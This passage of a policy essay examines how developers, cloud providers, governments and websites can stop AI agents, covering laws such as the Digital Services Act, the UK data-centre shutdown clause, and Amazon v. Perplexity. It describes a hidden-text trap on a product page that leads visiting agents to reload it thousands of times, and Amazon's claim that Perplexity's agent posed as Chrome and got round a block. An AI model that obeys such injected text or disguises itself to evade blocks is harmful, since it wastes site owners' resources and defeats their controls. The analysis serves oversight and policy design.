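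The company should also be able to identify which agents or accounts created the risk. OpenAI could point to past conduct by Musk's companies, which is some evidence, but not to anything Cursor's users had done. Judged as a safety stop, Anthropic's action against Windsurf plainly fails this test. It may still be legitimate, since companies refuse business for many ordinary reasons, but failing the test removes any justification for acting without reasonable notice.

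### Laws that already restrain cut-offs

Several laws limit what a developer may do to a customer, but each covers only some agent services:

| Law | What a customer who loses access can get | Does it reach agent services? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Reasons; on larger platforms, also a complaint procedure | Partly, where the service stores or publishes what users provide | In force |
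| EU regulation on platforms and business users | Reasons, and usually 30 days' notice before termination | Stores where businesses offer agents to consumers, but not the direct sale of a model | In force until a proposed repeal takes effect |
| EU Data Act | Help with moving to another provider | Probably many cloud-based services, when the customer chooses to leave | In force |
| Competition law | An order to restore supply, fines or damages | Yes, but usually only if the supplier is dominant | In force |
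| Contract and consumer law | Damages, or the removal of an unfair term | Yes | In force |

The Digital Services Act applies to intermediaries, companies that carry or store other people's information. When a hosting service suspends an account for illegal content or content that breaks its terms, Article 17 requires it to give the user a clear statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the rule the company relied on and whether software made the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, with exemptions for small firms, to offer a free complaint procedure and forbids them to decide complaints by software alone. The procedure matters because platforms reverse many of the decisions that users contest, as Pingen's figures showed.

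It is less clear whether an AI agent is a hosting service. A gallery where users publish custom agents resembles an ordinary platform. A private agent that reads invoices and pays suppliers stores some of its user's files, but it mainly carries out tasks. OpenAI's transparency reports under the Act cover account suspensions, so the company evidently accepts that the Act applies to at least part of its business. Even where the Act applies, Article 17 concerns action against what a user has provided. A company that drops a customer because a rival has bought it is not acting against anything the customer provided, so the Act probably would not have required reasons in the Cursor and Windsurf disputes.

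The EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and business users requires an online marketplace to give a business its reasons for suspending it, and normally 30 days' notice before ending the whole service. The marketplace may skip the notice if the law requires immediate action or the business has repeatedly broken the rules. A small company selling a bookkeeping agent in an AI developer's app store could rely on this regulation. Cursor could not, because it bought OpenAI's models for use in its own product, which it sold directly to programmers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law, with a transition period for some provisions. Repeal would remove the clearest notice rule that any agent seller now has.

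The Data Act makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider, but Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) observes that Europe's switching rules don't protect customers whose provider stops serving them.

Competition law can directly address shutdowns that have a commercial motive. In 1974 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Commercial Solvents, which dominated the supply of a raw material for a tuberculosis drug. The company had begun making the drug itself and stopped supplying Zoja, an existing customer that now competed with it. A dominant model developer that launched a coding agent and then cut off competing agents from its models would be doing much the same thing.

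Winning such a case requires proof that the supplier is dominant, and often that the customer can't manage without the supply. The court relaxed the second requirement in its 2025 *Android Auto* judgment for platforms that a dominant company has opened to outside developers. It also accepted that a company may refuse access that would compromise the platform's security, so a company that stopped an agent for genuine safety reasons would have a defence. American courts are more reluctant to order a company to deal with a rival. But in *Aspen Skiing* (1985) the Supreme Court upheld liability against a company that had ended a long and profitable collaboration without a good business reason.

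On the known facts, Cursor would have had a weak case. OpenAI's models accounted for 5% of its traffic, so they were hardly indispensable, and programmers could still reach them with their own keys or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. The 5% figure doesn't measure OpenAI's share of the market, but a court would want to know why Cursor couldn't offer other models.

Competition cases also tend to last for years, while a small company can fail in weeks, but authorities can choose to act sooner. In December 2025, before finishing its investigation, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend new terms that would have excluded rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp. Meta had argued that the chatbots strained systems it had built for other uses. Interim orders like this are probably the most useful tool competition law offers an agent company, but they are available only in serious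 cases against powerful firms.

Contract law covers every customer but gives a weak remedy, because the developer usually writes the contract. California law, which governs OpenAI's terms outside Europe, requires a company with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith. That duty might help a customer OpenAI suspended on a pretext, but courts generally won't use it to override a right the contract expressly grants. European consumers have more protection. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, which protects consumers but not businesses, lists as potentially unfair terms that let a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice unless it has serious grounds. It also lists terms that let a company end a contract and keep payment for services it has not yet supplied.

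Large customers can negotiate their own protection. Cursor's custom contract set out when OpenAI could cancel after a change of ownership and how much notice it could give. Small businesses, such as the wholesaler with an invoice agent, have the least protection because they are too large to count as consumers but lack the bargaining power to negotiate.

### Four proposed restraints

Developers could publish more exact grounds for suspension by replacing phrases such as "could cause risk or harm" with a list that separates illegal use, attempts to defeat safeguards, danger to other people and harm to the company's own business. New kinds of misuse appear constantly, so the list would need a general clause for serious, unforeseen dangers. Limiting that clause to temporary stops would keep it from making the specific grounds redundant. A company could publish its grounds without revealing its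 detection methods to attackers.

A second proposal is to separate the staff who order safety stops from those who sell the service. Banks have used a similar division since the early 2000s, when US regulators made large banks separate research analysts from the bankers whose clients the analysts rated. In an AI company, safety staff would need to know which customers run hospitals or payment systems, but their pay should not depend on sales, and a sales manager should not be able to start or cancel a safety stop. This guards against wrongful stops and against stops missed because staff fear losing revenue. The separation is weaker if both groups answer to the same chief executive, and a company with ten employees can't manage it.

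Some form of human review on request is already common. It would be more useful if the developer had to complete it within a fixed time, such as two working days for a paying customer whose agents have stopped. It would also help if the reviewer could see the customer's explanation and had not made the original decision. Spammers would flood a fast procedure with requests, so a developer could reasonably review established accounts first. The agents can remain paused during the review if the alleged danger is serious.

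Giving customers time to export their data would cost developers little. A suspended customer can lose the agent's records, its saved instructions and any list of unfinished jobs, which someone would need to take over the work safely. The developer could make the account read-only for 30 days, so that the agent can't act but its owner can download these records. The developer should withhold anything dangerous, such as stolen passwords, and keep evidence that investigators may need. Export won't preserve everything. TecAdmin reports that when OpenAI retires a model, the versions that customers have adapted stop working the same day.

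These proposals would work better if a company had to declare whether each stop was for safety. A company that cites safety could act at once, but it would have to tell the customer what the agents did, offer review and restore access when the danger ends. If the company simply no longer wants the customer, it would need no evidence about the agents but would have to give notice, perhaps 60 days, and refund unused payments. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have stopped serving Windsurf, but more slowly. OpenAI could have withheld Astra from Cursor immediately, since declining to provide a new model doesn't interrupt anyone's existing work.

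A company might still label a commercial shutdown a safety stop to avoid the notice period. It would then have to produce evidence about particular agents, and a customer who showed that the evidence was false would have a much stronger claim than one who only suspected the company's motive.

### Should a developer be free to refuse customers?

Companies that build models have good reasons to resist any duty to supply customers. Computing power is scarce, so serving one customer can mean turning away another. A competitor may use its access to copy the model. The developer may suspect misuse that it can't yet prove, and fear of a lawsuit could make it hesitate to cut off an agent that is about to do serious damage. A safety team needs roughly as much discretion as OpenAI's usage policies give the company. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes them as letting OpenAI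 withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service or anyone else.

A developer's freedom to refuse a new customer is easier to defend than its freedom to cut off an existing one overnight, because the existing customer may have built a payroll system around the model. The developer also invited that reliance, often by advertising its models as a foundation for other people's products, and it can usually give notice for much less than a sudden stop would cost the customer. If dropping a customer immediately saves the developer $10,000 in computing and costs the customer $200,000 in interrupted work, a notice period is worth having even if the customer covers that $10,000 in the price it pays.

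Requiring developers to supply every lawful customer would go too far while customers can choose among several capable models. Regulators would have to set prices and ration computing power, and developers that had to prove their case before refusing anyone would stop too few dangerous agents. This argument is weaker if one company's model becomes indispensable, or if several developers drop the same lawful customer at once. Competition law already allows for the first possibility, but it covers the second only if the developers acted together. A lawful business could therefore lose access to every leading model, without any company breaking the law, if each developer independently considered it embarrassing.

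## Limits on compute providers

A business that loses access to every leading model can still download a free one and run its agents on rented computers. The compute provider may then be the only outsider able to stop the agents, but it has few ways to stop only part of what an agent does.

### What a cloud company can see and cut

A cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) usually rents out virtual machines, each a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one. The company knows who pays for a machine, how hard its processors are working, and which internet addresses it exchanges data with. It normally can't read that data, because the agent and the websites it contacts encrypt it. It could often examine the machine's files and memory, but contracts usually restrict this, and some customers rent machines that keep their memory encrypted.

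Suppose the wholesaler runs its invoice agent on a rented machine, and the agent again sends suppliers dozens of copies of the same reminder. The cloud company has these options:

| What the company cuts | What it has to know | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| The account | Who pays for the machine | Everything the wholesaler runs with that company |
| The machine | Which machine the complaint concerns | Every program on the machine |
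| The machine's network connection | Which machine the complaint concerns | All online work, though files and memory survive |
| Traffic to one address | Where the agent sends its messages | Legitimate messages to the same address |
| The duplicate reminders alone | What each message contains | Nothing, if the company reads the messages correctly |

To block the duplicates and let new invoices through, the company would have to read the wholesaler's email. Cloud companies can do some filtering without reading email, and they commonly restrict the type of connection that mail servers use because spammers abuse it. But an agent that sends email through a website produces ordinary encrypted web traffic, in which the company can't distinguish a reminder from a payment query.

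One machine can also serve many people. If a small software firm runs 3,000 customers' agents on a single machine, switching it off to stop one agent would interrupt all 3,000 businesses. The firm could pause that agent without affecting the others. The cloud company should therefore usually forward a complaint about an agent to the firm, and cut off the machine only if the firm doesn't respond or the harm is too urgent to wait for a response.

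Cloud companies also sell access to models that they run themselves. In that case the cloud company is the deployer and can check each request, so the limits on deployers suit it better than the limits on compute providers. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that some cloud companies already promised certain customers not to keep logs, while still checking requests for abuse as they arrived. Google's version of the promise let it keep logs for 72 hours. When a company checks requests without storing them for long, a hacker or an official can obtain less later, although the checking software can still misclassify a request.

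### Agents that only the compute provider can reach

The main reason to use this layer is that some agents run on downloaded models. Another is that a user may build one agent from several companies' models, so that each company sees a fragment too small to seem worth monitoring.

Chan and colleagues expect compute providers to be most useful against large deployments. Someone running thousands of agents can do far more damage than someone running one, and will usually find it cheaper to rent hardware than to buy it. Deployments of that size also use enough computing for the provider to notice without reading the customer's data. Heavy use alone is little evidence that a customer is running agents, since film studios and weather forecasters also rent thousands of processors, so the provider would have to ask. If the customer is running agents, the provider could request proof of safeguards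 such as activity logs and agent identifiers.

A provider can also help a victim such as Hugging Face find out whose agents attacked it. When an attack comes from a rented machine, the provider can match the machine's internet address to a paying account. If the attacker hijacked the machine, the account belongs to another victim, but the provider has still identified somebody who can investigate.

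Compute providers can't shut down an agent that runs on a user's own computer, and a user who expects a shutdown can keep a copy ready with another cloud company. Providers are therefore better able to stop a large deployment, which is expensive to move, or a faulty agent that nobody is trying to hide.

### Monitoring much of society

More selective shutdowns would require closer monitoring, and Chan and colleagues warn that so few compute providers dominate the market that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. In a Commons debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science and technology committee, cited the British competition authority's estimate that AWS and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market.

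These companies' machines hold medical records, payrolls and newspapers' unpublished articles. Even a list of the addresses that a personal agent contacts could show that its owner has been consulting a clinic, a trade union or a bankruptcy lawyer. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could steal such information from a provider with lax security. Onwurah pointed out that US law can compel American cloud companies to hand over data they hold in Britain, so records collected to catch dangerous agents could end up with a foreign government.

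Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce these risks. A third party could hold the logs, and providers could disclose what they collect and what governments ask them for. Courts and regulators could also treat users who adopt safeguards more leniently if their agents later cause harm. This would encourage users to adopt safeguards without requiring cloud companies to refuse everyone who doesn't.

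Concentration also increases the damage from a mistaken shutdown. Another MP, Victoria Collins, said in the same debate that about 55% of central government organisations have more than 60% of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American companies. According to Onwurah, the government doesn't track its own dependence on them. A minister who ordered a cloud company to shut down a data centre might not know which public services would stop working as a result.

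### The UK's data-centre proposal

That debate, on 16 June 2026, was about a bill to update Britain's cybersecurity rules. A proposed addition to the bill, new clause 12, would have allowed ministers to take the power to switch off whole data centres. Two weeks earlier, Labour MP Alex Sobel had complained that there was "no big red button" for this (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Sobel worked on the clause with ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported the clause.

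The text appears in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Regulations could empower the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that it runs, in an emergency. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- there is a security or operational compromise of a network or information system that the bill covers;
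- an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise has a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This threshold sets a high bar for the size of the harm and a fairly low one for its probability. The wording also leaves out some of the most worrying agents, because it defines "used or deployed" as available to essential services or to "a substantial number of individuals" in the UK. Read literally, the clause would not cover an attacker who rents machines for a private swarm of agents, the case in which the compute provider's power matters most.

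The clause also might not cover a superintelligent system still under development. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, as saying that the clause would help in that case. Parliament could close both gaps by dropping the availability test, at least for an AI system that has already compromised an essential service.

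The clause doesn't require the Secretary of State to try a narrower measure before closing a data centre. According to Hansard (2026), Sobel supported his case by citing the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, which disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments. Shutting down a data centre that hospitals rely on could cause similar disruption, so the Secretary of State should first issue an order against one AI system whenever that would work.

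Sobel told MPs that any operator served with a shutdown direction would have an immediate right to apply to the High Court. However, the text attaches that right only to a separate power to enforce duties that regulations would impose on data centres, such as installing shutdown equipment and holding emergency exercises. Under that power, the Secretary of State or their designee could close an operator's premises or turn off its systems if they reasonably believed that the operator was breaching those duties or was about to.

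The Secretary of State would then have to give the operator or provider written reasons and tell it about its right to go to court. The High Court could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add others, or order compensation. An operator that obeyed the original shutdown order would not have this route. It could still seek ordinary judicial review, in which judges mainly ask whether a minister acted lawfully, not whether the decision was the best one. The clause does not give the data centre's customers notice or their own route to court, although many of them would have had nothing to do with the emergency.

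Parliament would learn of a shutdown sooner, because the Secretary of State would have to report each direction to it, with reasons, within seven days. The Secretary of State would also have to try to arrange a debate in both Houses. These duties would discourage a minister from using the power casually, but a business could lose a week's work before the report appeared.

The government did not endorse the clause, and Sobel chose not to push it to a vote. MPs voted down three other amendments before passing the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords.

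The government's own amendments in the Lords contain better safeguards, although they cover risky suppliers in general. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) sets out a power to order certain organisations, including those that provide essential services, to stop using a supplier's product when it creates a risk to national security. A minister could presumably use this power to make a hospital disconnect one supplier's agent without shutting down the data centre.

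The minister could give an order only if they considered it necessary and proportionate, and would have to consult the organisation and the supplier where practicable, give reasons and publish a notice. National security could override the duties to consult, explain and publish, and the minister could forbid the organisation to reveal that the order exists. But the annual report to Parliament would have to state how many orders the minister gave, varied and revoked, and the amendment makes no exception for secret orders.

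### Perez's emergency power over infrastructure

Perez also wants a public authority to have emergency power to order stops at the infrastructure layer. He would combine this power with a duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Supervising authorities and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence that must support a stop.

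The power to order a shutdown would achieve little without a duty to maintain the means of carrying it out. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and identify what was missing where a stop was possible in principle but nobody made one. For agents it was mostly the technical capacity, whereas for economic and informational harms it was mostly legal authority or an institution to use it. The classification depends on the models' judgment, but it suggests that many orders to stop an agent would fail because the recipient could not carry them out.

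A cloud company sees little evidence itself, but a public authority could combine the company's account records with evidence from the victim and any deployer before deciding whether to stop the agents. The authority would also have to coordinate the stop across cloud companies, because an order to only one would alert the user, who could restart the agents with another. In Perez's survey of 40 AI laws and other governance instruments, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop.

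### Parler and Unit 8200

Two well-known cases in which a cloud provider cut off a customer show what other customers can expect, though neither involved AI agents. In one, AWS told the social network Parler on 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, that it would suspend Parler's account the following night. AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that it said encouraged violence, and it concluded that Parler could not police its users effectively. AWS did not need to search private files to find the posts because they were on a social network.

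Parler sued, arguing in part that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. On 21 January a federal judge, Barbara Rothstein, refused to order AWS to restore the service. Other clauses in the contract allowed AWS to suspend or terminate the account immediately, and Parler had not denied being in breach. Parler received reasons, a little more than a day's notice and a prompt hearing, but it remained offline until it found another host in mid-February. The suspension also cut off the many users who had posted nothing violent.

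Microsoft made a much narrower cut in September 2025, when it disabled particular storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry but continued its other services to the ministry. The Guardian had reported in August, seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement, that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using the company's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the cut and said the company did not permit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

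Smith said that Microsoft had not read the ministry's files and had relied on its own business records, including accounts and internal messages. This shows that a cloud company can sometimes target a shutdown fairly precisely without inspecting a customer's content. But Microsoft opened the inquiry only after journalists prompted it, and an earlier Microsoft review, published in May, had found no evidence that anyone was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article. A customer that can move its data elsewhere has little need to appeal a shutdown, and a shutdown that takes seven weeks may have little effect.

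### When a compute provider should act

A strict rule would let compute providers cut off a customer without notice only on a reasoned order from a competent authority or to stop an immediate threat to their own network. This would keep providers from judging their customers' conduct. On the known facts, neither the Parler cut-off nor Microsoft's would have been allowed, although both providers could still have ended the business relationship after reasonable notice.

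The rule is too strict for some emergencies. Suppose an agent on a rented machine is copying patient records from a hospital. The agent doesn't threaten the provider's network, and it may have taken the records before any authority issues an order. The provider should be able to act on credible evidence of serious harm in progress. It can often test a complaint without reading any content, by checking whether the machine was exchanging large amounts of data with the hospital at the times reported.

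The provider should then disconnect the machine from the internet but leave its files and memory intact, which preserves the customer's work and the evidence. If a day offline would cost a harmless customer $2,000 and stopping a harmful agent would prevent a $200,000 loss, the earlier decision rule justifies disconnection once the probability of harm exceeds about 1%. The provider would need much stronger proof to delete the account.

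If compute providers were banned from inspecting content by default, they would miss some agents that should be shut down, as Microsoft's first review suggests. The ban is still the better default, because the alternative is searching millions of harmless customers' work for a few dangerous agents, and the most determined attackers can encrypt their work. The ban should not apply when the customer consents or a court authorises a search of a particular account.

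Publishing the number of government requests would take little effort, and the British amendment on suppliers shows that a count can be public even when an order is secret. The count should include informal requests. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed a model in June 2026 because the US government asked it to, under voluntary agreements and without an order. The number of requests alone can't show whether any particular cut-off was justified, so providers should also publish how many customers each kind of request affected and how many cut-offs they later reversed.

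## Limits on websites and on people who report agents

A website can refuse an agent entry to its own service, which leaves the agent free to work elsewhere. It can also complain to the deployer, which may then stop the agent everywhere. The power to complain needs tighter limits, because a false complaint could leave a user unable to use the agent at all, rather than just on one website.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

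Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent, in 2025. If a customer asks for a product on Amazon, the agent can use the customer's account to find it and place the order. It sends screenshots of the page from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's account of its dispute with Perplexity. In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent in its store, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity refused to label it as an agent, so Amazon blocked it. According to the letter, Perplexity released a version that got round the block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it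 knowingly changed the agent's label to do this.

Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and also confine them to the public parts of the site, so identification alone would not have satisfied Amazon. An agent that obeyed both rules could compare prices but not use a customer's account to buy anything.

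Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers without permission, because Perplexity's servers direct its agent and the agent acts with some autonomy. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which a company kept causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

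Perplexity answered that it is the customer who enters Amazon's site, and that the agent is only a tool, like a browser that fills in an address at checkout. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

On 9 March 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, though she indicated that the decision was close. The order would have barred Comet's agent from Amazon for every customer. An appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

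On 4 August the same court, the Ninth Circuit, overturned the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the CFAA punishes a person who gains entry to a computer, and that the agent is a tool, not a person, so the customer gained entry with the tool's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

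The judges were unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon said that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, but Smith considered this too abstract. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. According to Perplexity, the expert also couldn't fully reproduce the risks. A site can block an agent on its own without such evidence, but it needs evidence when it asks a court to restrain the agent's developer.

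The decision covers only the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws, on the facts then before the court, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in some other way. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit declined to reconsider it. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

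At a November hearing, the trial judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but allowed claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on how Comet communicates with Amazon, so a version that communicates differently could lead to a different result.

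### What a site may exclude

The ruling in Perplexity's favor does not require Amazon to admit Perplexity's agent. The court said expressly that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with its customers, and the ruling does not prevent Amazon from blocking agents by technical means.

When Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse in September, it told shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. All of Amazon's stated objections were to Meta's conduct, but Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that those conditions bind the shopper and not Meta. If Amazon enforced them strictly, a household could lose its account because of a design decision Meta made.

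Technical blocking works best against agents that identify themselves, and disguised agents may get through. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists what named automated visitors may read, but the file is only a request. Amazon's file disallowed 99 named agents in September. Meta, however, had published no name for Muse, which uses an ordinary browser and whose activity looks to websites like the customer's own. If sites can exclude labelled agents for any reason, fewer developers will label them, and agents that do damage will be harder to trace.

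Perplexity argues that its agent does only what the user could do. This argument is strong for a single purchase, because Amazon would have accepted the same order from the same account if the customer had clicked the button. But the agent's developer may see the account pages of millions of customers, and an agent can request hundreds of pages where a shopper would read ten. These differences justify limiting the rate of requests and setting conditions on how the developer handles passwords and screenshots, but they don't justify excluding an agent that meets those conditions. A site that still excludes such an agent is making a business choice.

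Most shops should be free to block agents. If one shop blocks a customer's agent, the customer can go to another or place the order by hand, and a small retailer shouldn't have to redesign its site for every new agent. Amazon can also point out that it follows the rule it wants for others, since its Buy for Me agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*.

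A site's choice to exclude agents is harder to defend when the customer has no good alternative. Someone who can't see or can't use a mouse may depend on an agent to renew a prescription or claim a benefit, so excluding the agent may in practice exclude the person. Exclusion can also protect a site from scrutiny. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, told the Ninth Circuit that journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools that work through volunteers' accounts. The Institute argued that this shouldn't be treated as hacking and did not claim a right of entry, but a site that blocks all such tools makes the same research impossible.

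European banking has a rule that could work for essential services. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a bank must let licensed outside companies access a customer's payment account if the customer consents and the companies identify themselves. The bank may refuse a company only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must tell the customer, report the refusal to its regulator and restore access when the reasons no longer apply. A similar rule for benefit offices, pharmacies and utilities would give developers a reason to label their agents. It would be costly to run, because somebody has to license the companies, and it would be excessive for ordinary shops.

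### From a complaint to a shutdown

A site that can't keep an agent out may complain to the agent's deployer. Amazon sent Perplexity such a complaint, though it demanded changes only in how the agent behaved on Amazon. The letter's sender gave his name and the relevant dates, and identified the rules that Amazon said Perplexity had broken. He cited press reports of security flaws but included no logs. He sent the letter on a Friday and demanded an answer by 5 p.m. on Monday. Two companies with lawyers can manage such an exchange, particularly after months of argument, but the customers whose agent was in dispute had no part in it.

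Complaints about a single faulty agent would need a faster and more routine procedure. The table shows what would happen to a report that the household's agent has started spamming a gardening forum, assuming that the agent carries an identifier.

| Step | What should happen | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The forum records the problem | It saves the posts, their times and the agent's identifier | A spammer uses a copied identifier, so the forum blames an innocent agent |
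| The forum reports to the deployer | It sends those records and says which rule the agent broke | A competitor invents the posts or sends the same report under 50 names |
| The deployer investigates | It compares the report with its own log | The complainant has tricked the agent into misbehaving, so the log confirms the report |
| The deployer acts | It pauses the agent and asks the household what happened | A flood of reports leads the deployer to shut agents down without checking |
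| The deployer closes the case | It restores the agent or ends the session, and tells both sides | The complainant reports the restored agent again |

The deployer's log is the best defence against invented reports. If a competitor claims that an agent sent 300 messages at noon and the log shows it was idle, the deployer can reject the complaint in seconds. This works only if the deployer keeps logs and the identifier is genuine.

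Logs give less protection against a trap. Suppose a shop hides text in a product page that tells visiting agents to reload the page 5,000 times. A rival's agent obeys, and the shop reports it with accurate records. The deployer should pause the agent, which is wasting the shop's capacity and is evidently easy to manipulate. But the deployer should also check what the agent read just before the trouble began. If the deployer finds the hidden text, it can block that page and let the agent resume work elsewhere.

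A flood of false reports can cause both wrongful and missed stops. Suppose a deployer receives 1,000 genuine reports a month and spends ten minutes checking each, or about 170 hours in total. If a competitor uses software to send another 20,000, checking them all would take 3,500 hours. If the deployer checks reports in order, one about an agent stealing passwords may wait for weeks. If it instead shuts down any agent that attracts three reports, the competitor needs only three false names to disable a rival's booking agent on the busiest day of the year.

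### What copyright complaints show

Copyright owners have been sending huge numbers of online complaints for years. Under a 1998 US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an owner who finds an unauthorised copy of a work online can send a notice to the company hosting it. The notice must identify the work and the copy, and include contact details, a signature and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unlawful. A host that promptly removes the copy is protected from paying damages for it. Removing the copy is therefore usually safest for the host, even if the complaint is weak.

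The host must then tell the person who posted the material, who can send a counter-notice. The counter-notice must give the person's name and address, accept the authority of a federal court, and state under penalty of perjury that the person believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake. The host forwards it to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues first. Lawful material therefore stays offline for about two weeks even when the counter-notice succeeds.

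*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of these notices, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. More than 28% were questionable, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. Nearly 5% targeted the wrong material, and another 24% raised other concerns, such as possible fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Google was then processing an average of two million requests a day, compared with a few dozen in all of 2008. If the sample was typical, close to 100,000 requests a day targeted the wrong material.

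A court might have upheld many of the questionable notices, so the 28% is not an error rate. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* also objects that a sample made up mostly of notices to Google can't support claims about all takedown notices. The objection is fair, because notices to a small web host may be more or less careful than those sent to Google.

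The kinds of mistake may be more useful than the percentage. Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)* reports that the problems with automated notices were mostly misidentified works, while notices from smaller copyright owners more often rested on a weak legal claim. Complaints about agents would probably divide in a similar way. Security software would sometimes name the wrong agent, and a shop owner would sometimes complain about an agent that had only compared prices. Requiring complaints to include times and identifiers helps with the first mistake, and requiring them to state which rule the agent broke helps with the second.

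Competitors have also used copyright notices against each other. In a 2006 study, Urban and Laura Quilter found that 57% of the notices asking Google to remove search links came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. Some of those businesses will have had good claims, since competitors do copy each other. Google alleged clearer abuse in a 2023 lawsuit, claiming that the defendants had used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false notices about more than 117,000 web addresses to get competitors' pages removed from Google's search results.

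Later figures from YouTube suggest that the rate of abuse depends on who can complain. For the first half of 2021, the company reported that more than 8% of the videos targeted through its public complaint form had received abusive requests. The rate was more than 30 times lower for tools that it reserves for copyright owners with a record of valid claims. YouTube itself decided which requests were abusive, but its classification alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

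### Why false notices rarely bring a penalty

Under the 1998 law, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright is liable for the resulting damage, including legal fees. But it is hard to prove what the sender of a notice knew. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove Stephanie Lenz's 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Lenz sued. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit decided that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice, but that a sincere belief that the use is not fair protects them even if it is unreasonable. The two sides settled in 2018.

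The threat of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to represent the copyright owner, not to the claim that the material infringes copyright. A victim of a false claim must pay for a lawsuit over what is often a small loss, and the sender may have used a false name or live abroad. In 2015 Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, won about $25,000 against a man who never appeared in court. He had used a false copyright claim to remove an interview he had given.

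Suppose a false report about a rival's agent diverts $5,000 in sales to the person who files it. The penalty is $25,000, but victims obtain it in only 1 case in 1,000. The average penalty per false report is then $25, so the fraud is profitable. Raising the penalty to $250,000 would raise the average to only $250, and would frighten honest people who aren't sure of their facts out of reporting. A smaller penalty that the deployer can impose quickly is likely to deter more false reports.

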